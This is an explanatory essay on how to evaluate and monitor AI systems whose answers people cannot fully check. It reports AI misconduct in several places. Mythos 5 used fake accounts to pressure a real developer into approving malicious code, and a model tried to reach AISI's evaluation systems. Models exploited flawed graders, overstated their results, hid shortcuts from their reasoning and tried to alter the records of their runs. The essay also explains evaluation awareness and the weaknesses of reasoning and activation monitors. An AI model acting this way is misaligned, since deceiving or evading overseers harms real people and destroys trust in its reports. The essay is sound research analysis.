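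Any mathematician would notice the missing word in Fermat's theorem, but a slip is much harder to notice in a statement that depends on hundreds of definitions, particularly if a machine wrote some of them. Readers can also overlook a small condition that matters. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is about fluids under a smooth outside force, and anyone who missed that would think the proof settled more than it does. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

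Proof checkers also work only on what someone can formalise. Marro and colleagues point out that formalising an informal mathematical proof often takes more effort than finding it. AI systems can now supply much of that effort, as the Navier–Stokes proof shows, but this doesn't help with a medical diagnosis or a bridge design, where the hard part is stating what would count as correct.

Even a perfect check of a proof may not explain why the theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand separate cases. Many mathematicians were uneasy about a proof they couldn't read. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in Coq, another proof assistant, which removed almost all doubt that the theorem was true but did not replace the cases with an idea that a person could hold in mind.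 People can now establish that a theorem is true without understanding why at all. According to Chandra and colleagues, some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve open mathematical problems had no formal mathematical expertise. This doesn't affect a test score, but it matters for monitoring, because the verdict "correct" doesn't show what method the machine used or where else that method would work.

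### Contradictions between answers

When no proof is available, an examiner who doesn't know the right answers can still look for answers that can't all be true. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They asked models sets of questions whose answers have to obey a simple rule, and counted the violations.

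"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" looks for contradictions between a model's answers, which can reveal mistakes even when humans can't check each answer. It tests this method on chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine far stronger than any human gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4's forecasts of sports records moved up and down over the years, although a record can only improve. An AI system deciding on bail granted it to a defendant only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

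A contradiction can also show the minimum size of the error. Suppose a model puts the chance of an event at 60% and, when asked separately, puts the chance that it won't happen at 55%. These add up to 115% instead of 100%. Whatever the true probability is, the errors in the two forecasts total at least 15 percentage points, so at least one forecast is off by 7.5 points or more.

Paleka and a larger group used this to score forecasters in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They treated each forecast as a price at which the model would buy or sell a bet. In the example, the model would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and 55 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sold it both bets would collect $1.15 and pay out exactly $1, and that 15-cent profit measures the contradiction. The group found that forecasts from models with fewer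 such contradictions also tended to prove more accurate.

That is useful evidence, because an examiner can measure consistency at once but may wait years to measure accuracy. But it is only a correlation. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question avoids the kind of contradiction in the example without knowing anything about the subject. If developers trained a model to pass these checks, its answers could become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and the correlation might then disappear.

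The method also depends on people recognising that two questions are related. Anyone can see that a record can't get worse, and chess players can see which boards are equivalent. But nobody would check a model's answers against a rule that no person had thought of.

### Models that criticise one another

Marro and colleagues built a whole benchmark around the search for errors, which they call Critique-Resilient Benchmarking. They designed it for what they term the *post-comprehension regime*, in which ordinary benchmarks can no longer measure progress among the best models because at least one of these conditions holds:

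- People can't reliably write questions that are hard enough.
- There are no trusted answers, and people can't practically verify those that a model proposes.
- People can't judge an answer as a whole.
- Difficulty ratings lose their meaning, because people can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous or defective one.

Models therefore write the questions, answer them and criticise the answers, and people rule only on specific objections. Each objection must include supporting evidence, called a witness. A critic can object that an answer is wrong and give a counterexample, that the question is defective and give two readings with different answers, or that the answer is too obscure to check and point to the missing step.

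A model that writes a question must also answer it. All the other models then look for faults in both, and one successful objection removes the question. This stops a model from winning with problems that nobody could solve. If no objection succeeds, each of the other models tries to answer the question, and the model that wrote it accepts or criticises each answer.

The two sides can argue about a criticism for up to five turns each. The six models not involved then vote. If they are unanimous, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a person decides after reading the criticism, the witness and the debate. In one case that went to a person, an answer gave the formula for one measure of the size of a mathematical operator but used the name of another. The answering model admitted the error during the debate. Five of the six models upheld the criticism, but GPT-3.5 voted against it, even though the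 reasoning in its statement concluded that the criticism was valid.

The ranking uses the same curve as item response theory. The probability that model b succeeds on question i by model a is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is b's strength at answering. The question's difficulty is α + δ, where α is a's strength at setting questions and δ is how far this question departs from a's usual level. If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0.5, then β exceeds the difficulty by 0.5 and b has a 62% chance of succeeding. The fitting procedure infers the difficulty from who succeeds, so nobody rates it beforehand. The parameter α also reflects a's skill as a critic. When an answer survives, the results don't show whether the question was easy or the critic missed an error.

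The team asked eight models for one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, with up to five attempts at each. The last column below comes from a separate check by a stronger model, GPT-5.4.

| Model | Questions that passed, of 44 | Answers GPT-5.4 judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 44 | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44 | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 96.7% |
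| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 39.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 31.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8 | 15.7% |

The benchmark's own ranking is much the same, with the first four models close together at the top, then Llama, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 last. The ranking correlates at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three recent mathematics competitions. When the team fitted the formula to some of the questions, the formula correctly predicted 92% of the results on the others, compared with 65% for a prediction that ignored the models' strengths.

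Marro and colleagues then replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn, including GPT-3.5. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 1, and they take this as a sign that a weak judge can settle disputes between strong models. The stable rankings are weaker evidence than they seem, because people had settled disputes about the answers in only 44 of the 1,897 contests between a question and an answering model. Different rulings in those few could hardly have reordered the list. The individual rulings are more relevant, and all the models usually agreed with the people on them, but the sample is small.

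GPT-5.4 also agreed with 88% to 96% of each model's criticisms, including 95% of those from GPT-3.5, which could answer hardly any of the questions itself. This supports the idea that finding a fault takes less ability than avoiding one. However, the F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses, are consistent with a sample in which the critic and GPT-5.4 hardly ever agreed that an answer was sound. The percentages therefore seem to measure how often an objection was justified, but not how many errors the critics missed.

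### What survival guarantees

The benchmark can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. If a sound adjudicator, meaning one that never accepts an invalid witness, upholds a witness of an error, the answer is wrong. If no critic produces such a witness, the answer has survived those critics, under that adjudicator, within the time and effort allowed, but it may still be wrong. An answer can also lose for being too obscure, even if it contains no error.

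In this experiment, 1,201 of the 1,226 successful answers survived because one critic, the model that wrote the question, had no objection. No other model had to check them.

Contradictions among the surviving answers show that some errors got through. The team used GPT-5.4 to compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%). At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The rate was between 14% and 19% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest models. The strongest models would rarely contradict each other if nearly all their answers were correct, but the same would happen if they made the same mistakes.

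An advantage over a fixed answer key is that an examiner can have new critics check old answers. Next year's models may refute an answer that today's models accept, which can change the ranking without anyone writing new questions.

Nobody has yet tried the method where it would matter most. People with a degree in mathematics or computer science could judge these disputes, spending about 90 hours on 186 claims, or roughly half an hour each, with any tools they liked. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that the method would fail if even one objection were too hard for them to judge. It also works only in fields where specific evidence that people can check shows when an answer is wrong, and many important questions fall outside those fields.

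### When there is no witness to check

Choosing what to research is one task where no human can fully check the answer. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can recognise the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident in the comparison and the scores differed by at least two points.

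The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The team estimated the human figure by picking another researcher's score at random for each proposal and checking whether the proposal with the higher score was the favourite. For the 50 pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

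The margin of error on a model's score is about ten percentage points, and with so few pairs, guessing alone would quite often score 55% or more. The human figure applies to comparisons that the team selected because people felt sure about them. Before the discussions and the selection, researchers' agreement was only 53%. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither people nor Fable could form a considered opinion, because people had only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable did little thinking and couldn't search the web.

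The other models did no better. Baig and colleagues found that almost all scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could plausibly explain most of the results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents but came close to chance here, so general ability doesn't seem to carry over to agreement with these researchers.

When a model and the experts disagree, it is harder to tell who is right. In the physics test, the specialists rechecked their calculations and found that the model was correct, but researchers who prefer one proposal to another have no calculation to recheck. A model with better judgement than the experts would also disagree with them, and the test would count this as failure. With current models, the simpler explanation is that they judge proposals badly, but the score isn't enough to establish that.

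*IdeaTaste* (2026) scores research proposals by how closely they match what researchers later published, instead of relying on opinions. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compared with research published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

This removes the argument over whose preference counts, but it brings back the main fault of the imitation game, because a brilliant idea that no human team pursued would score badly. The team partly answered this by having experts review proposals without knowing whether they came from a person or a model. The ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that most were weak rather than ahead of their time. But the experts were also human, and they were only predicting whether the ideas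 would succeed. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked for new physics problems similarly dwell on details that people find uninteresting.

### Judges that share the examinee's mistakes

When people can't judge answers and no witness is available, the obvious substitute is another model. A judge that shares a false belief with the model it is grading will miss errors that come from that belief. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' actual accuracy.

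To measure resemblance, one has to set aside the agreement that comes from both models being right. In its simplest form, the calculation is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of the questions. If they actually agree on 95%, their similarity is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72. Goel's team used a version that also accounts for the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

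They found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. This weakens most methods that rely on several models. A panel may be unanimous because its members learned the same error, and two debaters who share a false belief will never argue about it. A limited examiner most needs the models to disagree in these cases. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger in training, where feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

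An examiner can reduce the bias by choosing judges whose mistakes differ from the examinee's, but this requires knowing which mistakes each model makes. Goel and colleagues could measure this because they used questions with known answers. On questions that nobody can answer, the examiner has to assume that models that make different mistakes on easier questions also do so on hard ones.

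## Watching how a system reasons while it is tested

An examiner can grade a test correctly and still misjudge the system. The system may have reached the answer in a way the examiner didn't intend, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it found the middle colour by sorting arbitrary numbers. Or it may have behaved well only because it recognised a test, so the result is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. To detect either problem, examiners also examine the system's actions, its written reasoning and the activity inside its network.

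The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, looks for unintended routes with a *monitor*, a program that reviews the records of a run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, but still treats its counts as minimums. In one cybersecurity test, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. An examiner who looked only at the result would have recorded an ordinary failure.

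### Suspecting a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model states in its output or written reasoning from awareness that shows only in its internal activity. An examiner can measure the first kind by counting the runs in which the model mentions a test, but needs tools that read the network's internal activity to measure the second. To learn whether either kind affects the model's behaviour, the examiner has to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether it behaves differently. If it behaves the same either way, it has a property cheema calls *evaluation invariance*.

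In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported on the institute's pre-release tests of recent models. One test was an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developer intends when it has an opportunity not to. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

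The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is different from believing it. How often the model has the same thought during real work also matters. Its suspicions would distinguish tests from real work quite well if they arose in 96% of tests and 10% of real tasks, but not at all if they arose in 96% of both.

The figure doesn't show how the thought affected the model's behavior either. The thought may have made the model behave better or worse, or made no difference. But given the figure, an examiner can no longer assume that a model like this one treats a test as an ordinary task.

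### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. In both settings, an agent partway through a long task met a warning, restriction or other obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the obvious worry that models behave better when they suspect a test.

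An experiment helps explain the gap between tests and real tasks. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the test's real objective or a false one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. For example, an agent that lacks permission to open a folder may look for another way in if it thinks the examiner is testing its persistence, but will probably stop if it thinks the examiner is testing its respect for restrictions. The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often stated a wrong objective. The real tasks were not identical to the tests, so some of the gap may come from other differences. The experiment is better evidence because only the stated objective changed.

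A small trial by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, shows a change in the more worrying direction. The trial used a *honeypot*, a test scenario that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This does not necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the line also told the model what the benchmark measured, and the objective was what mattered in their experiment. The trial took a couple of days and the comparison covers one scenario, so peralice calls it very tentative.

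If the effect is real, honeypots make Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is. In one set of honeypots, it cheated in about 10% of runs, a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring method, Fable exploited the flaw. Overall, it seemed to overstate its results and exploit weak grading about as often as Opus 5.5.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between generations of models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models could have been trained better or could have known they were being tested, and better scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

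A model can also wrongly believe that its surroundings are artificial. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer, uninvolved in the test, to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same belief deserves less credit, because a model that expects an examiner to be watching has a reason to behave well.

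### What written reasoning shows and omits

Most leading models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. A language model goes through a limited number of processing steps for each token it produces, but it can build on the tokens it has already written. For a long problem, the written reasoning is therefore part of the work, like the intermediate results in a long multiplication. It can show an examiner things that the answer can't, such as that the model misread a question, guessed, or knowingly took a shortcut. AISI found, for example, that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning.

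A model's written reasoning is useful to examiners only to the extent that the model needs to write it and includes what is relevant. AISI tested how much models need to write by giving them mathematics problems without letting them show any working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the hardest problems any earlier model had solved would take about six. An examiner reading Astra's reasoning on a problem that hard might find nothing, because the model can solve it without writing anything down.

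The other requirement is weakening too. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving a given topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. These tests don't measure how often models leave topics out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for the causes of both trends. Models can solve more without writing if they predict text better before any further training, or if their design is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, can increase models' control over what they write, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model, but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models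 grow more intelligent. Developers can't easily avoid these trends because much of what makes models more capable also causes them.

Training can also damage the evidence directly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

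| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who had judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. The reasoning would seem to show a modest improvement, although the model was cheating more and hiding four times as much of it. ("Hiding" may be too strong, since the penalty could simply have discouraged certain words.)

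In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty, rather than training in general, probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalised run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even at the end of that run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was still worth reading, but a monitor couldn't assume that the model had taken no shortcut when it mentioned none.

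*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, finds that monitors do better when someone asks the model follow-up questions and gives the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. This requires reasoning that the examiner can read. ARC Prize had no readable reasoning for the state that GPT-6 Astra carried from one move to the next.

### Reading internal activity

Even when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, its activations contain information about how it computes its answer. The simplest monitoring tools are each trained to detect one concept in those activations, such as deception. They can score that concept whenever the model runs, but they miss anything they weren't trained to detect.

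Newer tools translate activations into sentences. In one common approach, researchers train a second language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. They start with activations from texts whose content they know, so they can check the answers. If the training works, the second model can then describe activations from a new run. Its description might show that the first model is treating its task as a test, even though the first model has not written this.

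Language models are good at producing plausible sentences, so a translator that recognises only the general subject of a conversation could guess the rest, and its guess would read like a real finding. One control is to alter the activations and check that the description changes to match. Another is to give the description to a separate model and see how well it reconstructs the original activations. If it reconstructs them poorly, the description left something out. Neither control solves the problem of representations that match no human concept, which the translator would have to describe in the nearest familiar words.

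Anthropic used internal readings to measure evaluation awareness in Mythos 5.2. As cheema explains, an investigator with tools for reading the network reviews the transcript of each audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

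This is a stricter measure than AISI's 96%, because it counts awareness only if it influenced something. The two figures come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of suspicions that had no effect. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the influence. A model could score 6 for refusing a harmful request because it noticed a test, or for taking a risk because it thought nothing was real. Anthropic could estimate the influence by suppressing the model's awareness internally, or by making the scenarios more realistic, and comparing how the model behaves.

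### METR's review of the evidence

Anthropic weighed this evidence in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, and METR's October review examined the part on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four weaker claims support this. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce it, and a review of the training Anthropic actually used, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

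Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their criticism of the evidence could be right even if the models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would weaken the assessment of current models and perhaps the evidence from experience with earlier ones.

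METR's evidence was also limited, since its reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. But that report included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

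For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had far more access, including extensive data that Anthropic hasn't published. That review covered a different risk, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show how much the extra access changes a verdict. The case for access is still strong, because an examiner with only the developer's report can check its argument but not what the developer left out. Apollo Research (2026) makes a similar case for letting outside examiners see inside the models. It notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers requires tests that minimise the risk of models deceiving testers, for example by deliberately underperforming, and argues that evaluation awareness makes this harder.

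### Evidence that fails in different ways

These sources can be useful even if none of them is reliable by itself. Suppose a monitor that reads reasoning misses 20% of the runs in which a model misbehaves, and one that reads activations misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6% of those runs will get past both. If the second monitor misses every run that the first one misses, 20% will still get past both, the same as with the first monitor alone.

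Different kinds of evidence have exposed problems in one another. Google could count unmentioned shortcuts only because they were visible in the solutions. From Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work, peralice first thought the grading program had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, but the code showed that the descriptions were false. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their own runs, but that their reasoning remained transparent when they did, and that METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning.

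Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, finds that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. He thinks current models are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. But these incidents are only the ones people discovered, so they can't show how many others left no trace. Rein also argues that developers should protect the systems that collect and display the evidence as carefully as any other critical part of their security, because several sources are no better than one if the model can interfere with all of them.

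Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's account, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are declining, some faster than they had expected. A more capable model may need less written reasoning and also be better at recognising tests, so an examiner can lose evidence from reasoning and behaviour at the same time. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.
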